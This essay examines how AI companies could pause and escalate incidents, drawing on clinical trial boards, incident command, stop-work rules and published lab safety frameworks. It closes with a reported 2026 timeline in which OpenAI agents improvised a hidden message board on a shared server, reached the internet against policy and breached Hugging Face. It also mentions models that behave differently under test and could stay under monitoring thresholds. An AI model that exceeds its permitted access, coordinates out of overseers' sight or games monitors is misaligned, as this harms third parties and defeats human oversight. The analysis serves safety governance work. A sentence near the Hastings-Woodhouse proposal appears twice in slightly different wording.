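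In the board's data, 56 of the 730 patients taking the two drugs had been harmed, according to *Consequences of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*. Pink Sheet's *Bristol-Myers' Enkaid, Riker's Tambocor Will Be Indicated Only for Life-Threatening Arrhythmias* describes these harms as deaths or non-fatal cardiac arrests, and reports 22 among patients on the matching placebos. In the final count, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo, according to Journal Watch's *Final report CAST study* (1991). Moricizine still looked safe, so researchers continued testing it in a second trial. They stopped in 1991, after 15 patients died or had a cardiac arrest in their first two weeks on it, compared with 3 on placebo.

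The board caught a danger that most doctors involved had not expected, but its caution also did harm. Between its September and April meetings, the count rose by 16 in the drug group and 10 in the placebo group. According to the University of Washington notes, the board's decision to keep itself blind was to blame. Blinding gives members' preconceptions more influence, though members may think it makes them objective, because they debate what they would do in either case instead of judging the actual result. An AI company should therefore give the committee judging sensitive results full access to them, while hiding them from people with a stake in the outcome.

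CAST also shows the risk of measuring the wrong thing. The drugs suppressed the irregular heartbeats that doctors had been measuring, but they also killed patients. Similarly, an AI model that triggers fewer alerts after retraining might be safer, or it might have become better at avoiding the monitor.

### A pause after one patient fell ill

Statistical boundaries help little when the warning is a single case. On 6 September 2020, AstraZeneca paused its COVID-19 vaccine trials worldwide after a British participant developed symptoms of a rare inflammation of the spinal cord. Independent reviewers and regulators then examined the safety data. The British trial resumed six days later, on 12 September, and the American trial resumed on 23 October, 47 days after the pause.

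According to the FDA's guidance, doctors can sometimes blame a drug for a single event if the condition rarely has another cause. For illnesses that also strike untreated people, they generally have to compare rates between groups. Spinal cord inflammation is rare but can occur without a vaccine, and one case is too few to compare. Independent neurologists later judged that the illness most likely had no known cause, so it is still hard to say whether this was a false alarm.

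The trial organisers could act on one case because a pause was temporary and did not require them to conclude that the vaccine was dangerous. Deciding that it was safe to restart was harder. Regulators in Britain and the United States were considering the same patient, yet the American trial restarted almost six weeks after the British one. An AI company that pauses a model worldwide might likewise need separate approval to restart in each country.

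### Why the first alarming result is often exaggerated

Trials that stop early because a treatment appears to work tend to overstate its benefit. Suppose a board checks the results halfway through. If the first half shows a very large effect, the board stops the trial and the researchers report that figure. Otherwise, the trial continues and they report the average of both halves. Early results that are too low by chance are therefore averaged with later data, but those that are high enough by chance to stop the trial are not.

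In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (2010), Bassler and colleagues compared 91 trials stopped early for benefit with 424 completed trials of the same 63 questions. On average, the relative risk in the stopped trials was 0.71 times that in the completed ones. So if a treatment cut deaths by 20% in the completed trials, it would typically appear to cut them by about 43% in the stopped trials. The gap was largest when the stopped trial had recorded fewer than 500 events, and it persisted even in trials with a formal stopping rule. For 39 of the 63 questions, the combined results of the completed trials showed no significant benefit.

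The comparison probably overstates the problem somewhat, because trials that happened to find small effects were more likely to run to the end. But any alarm that goes off at the first extreme reading has the same bias. Suppose a company pauses a model when it gives deceptive answers in more than 5% of weekly tests, and one week the figure is 6%. A retest will often give a lower figure even if nobody has changed the model. Crossing the threshold can still be a good reason to pause, but the company should use new data to judge how serious the problem is.

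### Testing escalation criteria on real AI incidents

AI companies and governments have begun to write criteria for escalating incidents, but few people have tested them. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, applied their own set of eight criteria to ten incidents. They chose the criteria from 27 candidates drawn from AI law and from fields such as public health, finance and aviation. They left out the intent of whoever caused the incident, partly because responders can rarely establish it in time.

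The criteria form a flowchart. Assessors first ask whether AI helped cause the incident and whether it falls within the framework's scope. A few dangers, such as theft of a model's weights, then trigger escalation at once. For everything else, assessors consider whether the incident belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders, whether it is irreversible, and whether the incident was a near miss that exposed a wider weakness. They then escalate the incident for an international response, send an alert, or discard it. For each of the ten incidents, the researchers worked out which step would have triggered escalation and what evidence was available at the time. They also varied details, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the result changed.

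Using the criteria, assessors escalated five incidents, issued alerts for two and discarded three. The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events in which AI's role was clear, such as a cyber-espionage campaign by a Chinese-linked group using Anthropic's Claude Code. Assessors also escalated two slower harms, because they could group small incidents with a shared cause. In one, users of the chatbot Grok were creating about 6,700 non-consensual sexualised images an hour at the peak. In the other, about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking.

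These last two successes are less secure than they look, because neither harm reached level 4 of the five-level severity scale in any category, and the flowchart normally requires level 4 to escalate on severity. Gomez and colleagues explain that the scale describes psychological distress and loss of dignity poorly, and cannot combine moderate harms of several kinds. Escalation therefore seems to have depended on the assessors' judgement as well as the written rules.

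The framework's opening questions ruled out three incidents. One was an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, in which nobody had confirmed that AI played a part. Another involved military targeting, which was outside the framework's scope. In the third, OpenAI allegedly failed to alert the authorities after its systems flagged violent conversations with a user who later carried out a school shooting. The questions excluded this case because AI had not caused the attack and was only a possible way to detect it. That may be reasonable for a framework about international responses, but a company using the same question internally could miss a serious failure of its own.

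Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that ten incidents are a small sample and that other assessors might judge them differently. The test also provides little evidence about false alarms because it did not include a large set of ordinary, harmless events.

Existing laws have larger gaps. California's SB 53, a law on advanced AI models, counts theft of model weights as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage, even though a developer might see the theft but never learn about the harm. The law's threshold for catastrophe, more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage, is clear but leaves out many serious incidents. The EU's AI Act refers to serious harm to health but doesn't give developers a way to measure it. Gomez and colleagues prefer the intermediate thresholds in EU financial rules, which cover, for example, incidents that affect over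 100,000 clients or last more than 24 hours.

For harms that have no clear start or end, they propose a method closer to a trial board's. A company would measure the normal rate of a problem, such as signs of psychosis among its users, and escalate when the rate rose abnormally. Companies would have to agree on definitions, collect data continuously and set the limits in advance. Otherwise each company would decide for itself what rate was normal.

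### Five warning levels for loss of control

The Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, has proposed a scale for a more specific danger, loss of control over AI. *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026) lists seven warning behaviours: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, acquiring resources without authorisation, pursuing a wrongly learned goal, and gradually drifting away from safe behaviour. The scale has five warning levels above a baseline, which describe how often these behaviours appear and how much harm they do.

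| Level | Typical signs |
|---|---|
| 0, baseline | No warning behaviours in research, testing or real use |
| 1, low | Warning behaviours only in research or controlled tests |
| 2, medium | Isolated incidents in real use, or several studies finding the same behaviour |
| 3, high | A consistent pattern across several real uses, or two or more behaviours together |
| 4, severe | Widespread incidents, three or more behaviours in one case, strategic concealment, or measurable harm |
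| 5, emergency | Controls and corrections no longer work, and harm is occurring on a large scale |

The scale gives engineers and ministers a shared vocabulary, but it is much vaguer than a stopping boundary. The report does not define "widespread" or "sporadic" with numbers. The OpenAI agent that got online in September 2026 might count as level 1, because it was not in public use, or as level 4, which includes systems that can operate outside their intended limits and actively undermine safety mechanisms. In a divided company, each side could pick the level that suited it.

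Tkeshelashvili and colleagues acknowledge that loss of control may happen in unforeseen ways, that dangerous systems may already be in wide use by level 4 of their scale, and that AI may act too fast for people to respond. They take no position on which level applies now. The scale would be more useful in an emergency if each level had a numerical test and a specified response.

### What AI companies can borrow

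A trial board knows before the trial starts what it will count, such as deaths within a year. An AI company may not know what to look for, as when OpenAI's engineers first saw the unauthorised agent traffic. Its list of criteria therefore needs a general provision for strange events that the other criteria don't cover. This provision would give overseers more discretion, so it should probably justify only a short pause.

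Trials also have a comparison group. In CAST, a run of deaths among heart attack survivors would have looked unremarkable without the placebo group. AI companies can sometimes create a comparison by giving old and new versions of a model the same tasks, or by releasing the new one to a random sample of users. But there is no comparison for an agent's first escape from its limits. The statistics also depend on patients' outcomes being mostly independent, but a thousand copies of one agent can all fail for the same reason.

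The largest difference is speed. CAST's board went about seven months between meetings during the critical period, while the OpenAI agent was online for hours. The FDA doubts that a full board is practical for very short trials. It suggests planned pauses before researchers raise the dose, or an independent monitor who can act faster. An AI company could similarly schedule a pause before it gives an agent internet access or begins a new stage of training. Once an agent is misbehaving, an automatic rule or a duty officer has to apply the threshold. The board can only set the threshold beforehand and review its use afterward.

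Unlike drugs, AI models may also respond to the rules of a trial. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite experiments in which models changed their behaviour when they detected a test. A model that learned the exact threshold for a pause might stay just below it, so companies may need to keep some details of their monitoring out of the material that models can read.

Written criteria are still worth having, even if they cannot be as precise as a trial's. People can argue about the threshold before they know whose project it will stop, and reviewers can check the decision against the criteria. Written criteria also make it harder to demand more evidence after an inconvenient alert.

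Independent review of the data may matter even more for AI than for drugs. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers hold nearly all the early evidence of most AI incidents and have the least institutional incentive to report it. A board like those in medicine would get logs and test results directly from staff outside the team that built the model. It would also need enough technical help to understand them without relying on the team's own summary, which would include only what the team chose to show.

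When the board only advises and executives decide, a faction that captures the board cannot stop anything through the board alone. Warnings are also harder to bury, because executives who reject the board's advice have to do so on the record. But they may still reject good advice. Advarra recommends that a trial's charter describe what happens when the sponsor disagrees with the board, including how the sponsor documents its reasons. For an AI agent, the charter must also specify whether the run stays paused while the executives decide.

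## Who may act first: incident command and stop-work authority

A monitoring board that meets twice a year cannot stop an AI agent at two in the morning. Someone on duty has to act first, and the company should decide in advance who is allowed to. Firefighters put one person in charge and expect everyone else to follow, while any worker in a factory or on an oil rig can stop work. An AI company can use both approaches, because stopping a system and managing what happens next are separate jobs.

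### One commander, whatever their rank

In the autumn of 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people, destroyed about 700 buildings and burned more than half a million acres in 13 days. Crews came from many agencies, but their radios used different frequencies, they had different names for the same equipment, and nobody was clearly in charge of all of them. Congress paid the US Forest Service to work with California's state and local fire agencies on a better system, and over the next decade they developed the Incident Command System. After the attacks of September 2001, the federal government required states and cities to adopt it to get emergency preparedness grants.

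The first person to reach an emergency takes command. A captain on the first fire engine becomes the incident commander and stays in command when more senior officers arrive. A chief who wants to take over must first get a briefing from the captain, and they then announce the change and when it takes effect. The chief can also leave the captain in charge and work under them.

At a small fire, the commander does everything. As the incident grows, the commander appoints chiefs for operations, planning, logistics and finance, who appoint people below them. The span of control, the number of people reporting to one supervisor, should stay between three and seven, and ideally be about five. If each supervisor has five people reporting to them, a commander can direct 155 people through three levels while dealing directly with only five.

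The commander also approves written objectives for each period, usually 12 or 24 hours. An objective might be to keep the fire north of a certain road until evening. In an AI incident, it might be to close all outgoing connections from a training cluster by 3 a.m. and copy the logs before anyone restarts a server. With objectives this specific, staff know when they have finished, and reviewers can later compare the orders with the results.

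Even in this centralised system, a safety officer on the commander's staff can stop a dangerous activity at once, without asking first.

When several bodies have legal authority over an incident, as when a fire spreads from a city into a national forest, they can form a unified command. Each sends a commander, the commanders agree on one set of objectives, and one operations chief gives the orders. Each body keeps its legal powers. AI incidents can cross boundaries too. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, neither company could give orders to the other's engineers, and a government with a shutdown power would have added a third authority.

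Software companies have borrowed incident command for outages. *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a book by Google engineers, describes a version in which only the operations team may change the live system, so that others don't make the outage worse with fixes the team doesn't know about. An outgoing commander stays on the call until the successor clearly accepts the job. The book advises declaring an incident early, for example if customers can see the problem or an hour of concentrated work hasn't solved it. An hour would be too long to wait if an AI agent were loose on the internet, but the advice to declare early still applies.

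At an AI company, the duty officer who stops a run could become the incident commander by default. A chief executive who joined the call would be an adviser until they formally took over. If the company fills the post by rota, a faction cannot easily choose who will be in command when an alert comes in. The commander's authority should cover only the response, which may require cutting off a team's network access for the night but does not require deciding the team's budget.

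### What researchers found about incident command

*The Incident Command System* (Bigley and Roberts, 2001) examines why a large American fire department stayed reliable when conditions changed quickly. It concludes that incident command keeps the control and efficiency of a bureaucracy without becoming rigid.

Part of the explanation is how easily the department could reorganise. Commanders added only the parts of the structure they needed, and people switched roles as the work changed. Authority could move to whoever had the relevant expertise, while the formal ranks stayed the same. If an approach failed, crews could pull back and start again with a new structure. Firefighters also had some freedom to improvise within rules and routines they all knew. They worked to build a shared picture of the incident, pass it on, and connect it with what others were seeing.

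The movement of authority may be the most useful finding for an AI company. The commander on duty may not understand the model-training software, and a junior engineer who does should be able to make the technical decisions without a promotion. But Bigley and Roberts studied only one department, whose members had trained together for years. Their study had no comparison group, so we cannot tell how much of the department's reliability came from the system and how much from the training.

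Critics have found that the system works less well in other settings. In *A Critical Evaluation of the Incident Command System and NIMS* (2006), Buck, Trainor and Aguirre examined its use by search and rescue teams in disasters. It worked best when the responders already belonged to a community, the work was routine for them, and few new groups formed to help. Large disasters often meet none of these conditions. Moynihan (2009), in *The Network Governance of Crisis Response*, found that the system, though formally a strict hierarchy, depended on trust and shared authority between organisations. Jensen and Waugh (2014) reviewed the American experience and found surprisingly little research on whether the system works as intended.

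An AI emergency could easily involve a new type of problem and a developer, a cloud company and a ministry that have never worked together. Naming an incident commander would then achieve little unless these organisations had practised together beforehand. Incident command also assumes that everyone agrees there is an emergency. When one is only suspected, people may still disagree about that, and a commander can organise the checking but cannot settle the question by rank.

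### Any worker can stop the job

Stop-work authority lets any worker halt a job that looks dangerous. Rosenbacke and colleagues cite the 2013 American rule for offshore oil and gas, which lets everyone on a facility stop work that creates an imminent danger, without fear of reprisal. Whoever receives the order must comply immediately, and the person in charge of the job makes sure it stops in an orderly way. Work restarts only when the person with "ultimate work authority" on the facility decides the danger has passed, and that person must record the decision in writing. New staff learn the procedure when they arrive.

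The right to refuse dangerous work is narrower than stop-work authority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites *Whirlpool v. Marshall*, a 1980 case in which the US Supreme Court protected workers who refuse a task because they reasonably fear death or serious injury. An engineer with only this right could decline to work on a dangerous model, but its training would continue without them.

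Toyota's version is the andon cord, which runs along the assembly line. Pulling it usually calls the team leader, and the line keeps moving until the car reaches the end of that work station. If the leader can fix the problem by then, a second pull cancels the stop. Otherwise, that part of the line, rather than the whole factory, halts automatically. The worker therefore doesn't need the leader's permission to stop the line, which halts unless the leader acts to keep it moving.

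An AI company could copy this for less urgent alarms. An engineer's alarm would pause the run after ten minutes unless the duty officer looked at the evidence and cancelled the pause, so the run would stop even if the officer were asleep. If an agent were already attacking another company's servers, the pause would have to be immediate.

### The launch poll

Before a rocket launch, the director asks each station in turn whether it is "go" or "no-go". A single "no-go" holds the rocket, and Rosenbacke and colleagues note that nobody has to win an argument to hold it.

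The poll suits decisions that people can anticipate, such as starting a large training run or giving an agent internet access. Holding a rocket on the pad is usually safe and reversible, but an abort after liftoff can kill the crew, so controllers cannot then treat every doubt as a reason to stop. AI companies should likewise expect that stopping over a single objection will do less harm before a hospital starts using a model than afterwards.

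A poll only helps if it includes the people with doubts. The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* launched in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made its booster rockets, advised against launching in the cold. Their managers overruled them after a private discussion. The presidential commission found that the officials who made the final decision did not know about the engineers' original advice or their continuing opposition. Everyone those officials asked said "go", and seven astronauts died. At an AI company, the equivalent mistake would be to poll department heads and leave out the engineer who had read the agent's logs.

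### How often staff use these powers

How often workers pull the andon cord varies widely. In a 1992 Harvard Business School case study of Toyota's Kentucky plant, Mishina reported that a worker pulled the cord nearly a dozen times a shift on average, and that about one of those pulls stopped the line. Managers treated frequent pulls as normal because most led to a quick fix.

On the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, workers also had the right to stop unsafe work. On 20 April 2010, the crew explained away a worrying pressure test and carried on. The well blew out that evening, killing 11 people. In a survey a few weeks earlier, 46% of crew members had said that some of the workforce feared reprisals for reporting unsafe situations, according to *Deep Water* (2011), the presidential commission's report on the spill.

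Other workers fear delay more than punishment. Weber, MacGregor and colleagues (2018) studied what helps and hinders people who might stop a job, and took their title from a worker's remark, "We can stop work, but then nothing gets done". An AI company that wanted staff to use their stop-work authority would have to show them that a halt was acceptable, perhaps by praising someone whose alarm turned out to be false.

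However, a count of halts is hard to interpret. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that frequent stops may mean either vigilant staff or a badly run operation, and they would rather count the decisions that changed after a challenge. A company should probably track both numbers, because a year without a stop at a fast-moving lab could mean that nobody dares to call one.

### Why people rarely abuse a short halt

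Good statistics on abuse of stop-work authority are scarce, but it should be rare in most of these settings because workers have little to gain from it. A Toyota worker who pulls the cord without reason gets a minute of the team leader's attention and then returns to the same work. An offshore worker who halts a job has to explain why to a supervisor, and someone else decides when it restarts.

People are more likely to abuse the power to halt work when they gain something from the halt. In 2003, an Australian royal commission led by Terence Cole reported that construction unions had misused safety complaints to win industrial disputes. Unions rejected the findings as politically biased. But even an hour's halt can give workers bargaining power in a dispute, because concrete may be ruined if they stop halfway through pouring it. Pausing a model an hour before its public launch could give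 a faction in an AI company similar bargaining power.

The power is also more tempting to abuse when its effect is permanent. From 1652, a single deputy in the Polish parliament could end the session and cancel everything it had passed. Foreign governments bribed deputies to do so. A "no-go" in a launch poll is much less attractive to a saboteur, because the team can fix the problem and hold another poll.

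AI companies are somewhere between the factory and the building site, because most engineers who stopped a run would gain nothing, but a rival team might get the computers the run had been using. The company could remove this benefit by leaving the computers idle for the first day of any emergency pause. That would waste money, but a researcher who wanted the machines would no longer have a reason to raise a false alarm. A second halt, like any renewed pause, should require new evidence.

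### Two proposals for AI

Hastings-Woodhouse considers what would happen if the US government took over the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks. In this proposal, any member of the technical staff, however junior, could order an immediate halt to a training run, and a single point of contact would carry out the order. More senior staff would take turns in this post and stay away from the model while on duty, so that it could not talk them out of halting the run.

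The staff who called the halt would then have to justify it, perhaps by reporting to the project's compliance and risk teams within an hour. If the threat seemed credible, the report would go to the board and a senior government official within several more hours. Each extension would need approval from someone more senior. If nobody resolved the matter lower down, the board would decide whether to extend the halt or restart the run. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same point of contact, because the data centre would have no outside connection that allowed a remote shutdown.

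For urgent reports, Hastings-Woodhouse suggests copying CRITIC, a system the US government set up in 1959 to warn the president and other top officials of national security threats. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Any official could write a message, and the National Security Agency sent it to every recipient at once, ahead of less urgent traffic. The State Department still holds exercises in which staff try to deliver a message in under ten minutes. An AI company could let any engineer send a warning to the duty officer, the safety committee and the board at the same time, so that no manager could hold it back.

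The proposal acknowledges that someone might sabotage the project under the guise of a safety concern. An alternative is to let staff request a pause but not impose one, and to require the compliance or risk team to review requests quickly. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks the right choice depends on how fast a loss of control could happen. If an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or minutes, even a quick review might come too late. Such a fast takeoff is speculative but hard to rule out, so the more cautious policy is to let anyone stop a run and require senior approval after an hour.

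This is a sensible balance. The point of contact only carries out the order, so the main danger is that nobody can reach them. A deputy would help, and so would an automatic pause if neither answers within a few minutes.

 A deputy would help, and so would an automatic pause whenever neither of them answered within a few minutes.

In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an outsider the power to stop work. Anthropic and OpenAI said in September 2026 that they would let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees. Under the proposal, these evaluators would become supervisors, and one named person on the team would hold the power to stop work. That person would not report to the chief executive. All participating labs would pay into a shared fund for the team's salaries, so that no lab could punish its own supervisor by withholding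 pay.

The supervisor could block only the actions on a short public list, such as starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain capability level, or letting agents operate outside a closed test environment. Concerns would normally go to a senior person at the lab, then to its board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. There would also be a short emergency stop that only the independent body could extend, and a fast right of appeal. The supervisor would have to record both stops and decisions not to act.

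The list works more like a launch poll than an andon cord because it mostly covers steps that a lab is about to take. A supervisor who needs several days to review a training plan may be no quicker than a committee when an agent escapes. The proposal also depends on labs signing a contract that gives an outsider this power. Its only request for now is that labs publish who can stop what, who can overrule that person, and whether anyone has used or tested the stop. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions.

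The table compares who does what under each arrangement.

| Arrangement | Who may call a halt | Who carries it out | How work resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Andon cord | Any worker on the line | The line stops automatically unless the team leader cancels | The team leader restarts the line |
| Offshore stop-work rule | Anyone on the facility | The person in charge of the job | The person with ultimate work authority decides, in writing |
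| Launch poll | Any station in the poll | The launch director | The team fixes the problem and holds another poll |
| Hastings-Woodhouse | Any technical staff member, or the president | The point of contact on duty | The board decides, if nobody settles it sooner |
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | The independent supervisor | The lab, under a contract | The emergency stop lapses unless the independent body extends it |

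### The case for a few trained people

The strongest reason to limit how many people hold this power is that each additional holder raises the chance that someone will use it by mistake. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes this problem. If each of *n* people can act alone and has a small chance *e* of acting wrongly, the chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For example, if 500 engineers can stop a run, and each has a 0.1% chance of stopping it by mistake in a given week, the chance of at least one mistaken halt that week is 39%. With ten trained officers who are no more careful than the engineers, it is 1%.

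But a small group may also miss more emergencies. Suppose five engineers notice a real one, and each independently has a 60% chance of pressing the button. The chance that at least one presses it is 99%. If they must instead ask an officer who grants 80% of justified requests, the chance that the button gets pressed falls to 79%.

These figures can go into the earlier example, in which a pause costs $1 million an hour and a real emergency does $50 million of damage an hour. If each mistaken halt lasts an hour, giving all 500 engineers the power to halt work costs about $490,000 a week more than giving it to ten officers. If a missed emergency continues for 24 hours, the wider power saves about $240 million on average each time a real emergency occurs. It is therefore worthwhile if real emergencies happen more often than about once every nine years. The inputs are all invented. The case for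 the wider power would be weaker if halts lasted much longer than an hour, or if colleagues who noticed the same problem waited for each other to act, as they often do.

Training also matters because stopping can be the wrong response. In *Failure Is Not an Option* (2000), the NASA flight director Gene Kranz recalls a rehearsal about two weeks before the first Moon landing. A simulated computer alarm appeared during the descent, and a controller called an abort. The instructors told the team afterward that the landing could have continued. The controllers then studied the possible alarms and wrote down which ones required an abort. When a similar alarm appeared during the real landing, they had an answer within seconds and let the astronauts continue.

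Similarly, an untrained engineer might stop an AI agent halfway through changing a customer's database and leave the data in a worse state than if the agent had finished. Each extra person with access to the stop control also adds an account that an attacker could steal.

Nuclear power plants separate raising an alarm from operating the controls. In the United States, only licensed operators may work a reactor's controls, but the law protects any worker who reports a safety concern. An AI company could similarly let any engineer demand a halt and have a trained officer carry it out in the safest way. The officer could choose how to stop the run but could not refuse to stop it for the first hour. This would keep most of the benefit of trained staff without letting one officer's doubt, or friendship with the team, block a justified halt.

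### What the companies have in writing

By the end of 2025, twelve AI companies had published safety frameworks describing how they would handle catastrophic risks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists conditions for halting a planned release among the features these frameworks share. Rules for stopping a system that is already running are less developed.

Anthropic's 2025 policy gave the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer the main decisions about training and release. High-risk cases also went to the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors, according to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025). The company promised to run exercises and to prepare procedures for pausing training, handling security incidents and restricting access to a released model. It has since revised the policy.

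At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff evaluated models and reported to the company's leadership and to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The group advised the leadership, which made the decisions. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, had a fast track for urgent reports of severe risks and recommended safety drills at least once a year. The fast track got reports to the group sooner, but work continued in the meantime unless the leadership stopped it.

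Under Google DeepMind's framework, response plans went to internal councils for approval when a model reached an alert threshold. The company said it aimed to inform government authorities if such a model posed a material risk to public safety. Meta promised to stop developing a model if safeguards failed, but only if the model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. The promise might not apply if another company's model already made the same attack possible.

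None of these provisions clearly lets a junior engineer stop a run alone. Staff may have that power in practice, since many companies keep their operating procedures private, and OpenAI's duty staff could shut down a run in September 2026, though slowly. But written authority is more useful to an engineer who has to wake an executive and say they have stopped the company's most expensive run.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored all twelve frameworks against 65 criteria, most of them adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest on escalation procedures, at 75%, because it promised regular safety drills to test its emergency plans. Anthropic, xAI and the Emirati company G42 scored 50%. xAI's procedures were fairly detailed, but the company kept discretion over every step. Google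 DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere scored 10% or less.

The companies did much better on rules for deciding whether to go ahead with a model. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50%, and six of them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, scored 75%. Companies have evidently put more thought into launch decisions than into stop-work authority. Stelling and colleagues also found that most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, and leave it unclear who has the final say or a veto.

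Five months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) had scored five companies on whether they had defined incident escalation procedures. Anthropic and xAI got 75%, OpenAI 50%, Meta 10% and Google DeepMind zero. The lower December scores for Anthropic and xAI might reflect stricter marking rather than weaker rules. Stelling and colleagues also caution that their scores measure what companies wrote down, which may differ from what they do.

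### Why public plans stay vague

In August 2026, Guidelight AI Standards graded five labs on what they had published about containing a model that acts against its own developer. ZURB's *Anthropic left Opus 4.6 live after it produced banned content* summarises the results. OpenAI came first with three out of five, mostly because it had paused workloads and described the steps it took. Anthropic and Meta came last, and Guidelight found no sign that Meta had a plan. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist, who once worked on safety at OpenAI, said a lab without a public plan was "winging it in response to this much faster adversary."

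Anthropic did well in one type of assessment and badly in the other, probably because the questions differed. A company can earn points for promising to write procedures for an emergency without telling anyone which systems it would disconnect or when. Adler's conclusion also goes slightly further than the evidence, since a lab might have a detailed plan that it keeps private, although outsiders would have no way to know whether it does.

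Lawyers have a reason to prefer vague promises. A company that breaks a very specific promise may face a claim of deceptive marketing, as one lawyer told TechCrunch, according to ZURB. California's SB 53 adds to the risk by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and allowing fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. Stelling and colleagues note that what would count as a violation is still legally unclear. A company that promises to stop any escaped agent within five minutes could therefore be in more legal trouble after a ten-minute delay than one that promised to respond "as appropriate".

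Companies can reduce this risk by publishing what they have already done. For example, a lab could report that a junior engineer stopped a test run in four minutes during a drill in March, without promising to respond as quickly in the next emergency. Outsiders would learn that the control worked and that junior staff could use it. The lab could give the detailed plan to a regulator in confidence, including the names of the people on call and the systems they would shut down first.

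## How warnings travelled at OpenAI in 2026

OpenAI staff saw signs of trouble at least three times before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. An internal team noticed unauthorised behaviour in late May, on-call staff traced an alert to the agents on 27 June, and incident responders found a compromised server on 5 July. OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know what the May team had seen. The tests restarted on 7 July, and within four days the agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers.

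Most of the times below (all in UTC) come from the technical report OpenAI published in August 2026. The report is the company's account of its own failure, and the outside investigators did not check the parts about who told whom.

### Three warnings before the attack

The agents were working on separate tasks, and OpenAI had not meant them to communicate, but they shared an internal server that supplied software packages. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent that needed a missing file left a note on this server asking other agents to upload it. Other agents found the note and added their own, and the server gradually became an improvised message board.

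By 26 May, some agents had also used the server to reach the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the board and found cases of internet access that OpenAI had forbidden. OpenAI's report doesn't identify the team or describe what it did with this information.

The second warning came on 27 June, when a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the scanning to ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit flaws in software. They also found that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. But the on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

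The advice may have seemed reasonable at the time. Scanning a network looks like normal work in a hacking test, so the alert was weak evidence of an emergency. The message board was stronger evidence, because none of the tasks called for one. But the responders had found the board and still let the run continue, so a lack of information cannot fully explain the decision. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company both missed warning signs and failed to act on them, and the June decision looks like the latter.

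Over the following week, the agents had administrator control of the server, and late on 4 July their activity overloaded it. Responders opened a security incident at 19:50 on 5 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) lists both the outage and the response under 4 July, based on a talk OpenAI staff gave at the Black Hat security conference in August.

### Why the July response did not stop the attack

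The responders found that someone had taken over the server, took it offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on 6 July, less than five and a half hours after they opened the incident. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July. But by 00:06 on 8 July agents had reached the internet again, and that afternoon they set up a new message board.

The response had repaired the server without changing the agents' behaviour. Rebuilding the server erased the old messages, but the agents could write new ones. Many of the agents ran on an experimental model that OpenAI had trained while the first board was in use, and the training had rewarded some similar workarounds.

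OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a summary published alongside the technical report, attributes the failure partly to poor communication. The May team had seen agents using the message board, but the leaders of the July response did not know it existed or understand why it mattered.

This explanation is incomplete, because the on-call staff had also found the board on 27 June, only eight days before the July response. The technical report includes the June alert, but the summary's timeline leaves it out. Either the June responders did not pass on what they had found or their message got little attention, and OpenAI has not said which. OpenAI also accepts slightly more blame in the summary, where it says some early signals "should have" led to an earlier response, than in the technical report, where it says they "could have".

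Incident command would not have solved this by itself. Its handover briefing passes information between commanders during one incident, but OpenAI staff seem to have treated the May observations, the June alert and the July outage as separate matters. Responders also need a shared log of anything odd that colleagues have recently seen on the same system. Searching it for the server's name might have turned up both earlier discoveries.

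The leaders would have had good reason to keep the tests off if they had known that agents with separate tasks were pooling what they learned and getting onto the internet. That behaviour suggests a problem with the agents as well as the server. But the June responders knew much of this and advised against stopping. Better communication would probably have worked only if OpenAI had also decided in advance what staff should do when they found agents cooperating without permission.

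OpenAI also did not use its monitors of agents' written reasoning on these tests. The company estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It made this estimate with hindsight, though, and the alert would have helped only if whoever received it had stopped the run.

### Two companies investigate the same attack

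When the attack began depends on what counts as part of it. On 9 July, agents broke into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing service, and later used the application as a base. On 10 July they found working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed online. They first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's own servers at 04:38 on 11 July, and continued until the company cut off their access on 13 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of them joined the attack.

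Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July according to its technical report, or on 16 July according to Willison's timeline. It was asking, as a customer, whether the attacker had taken any OpenAI data.
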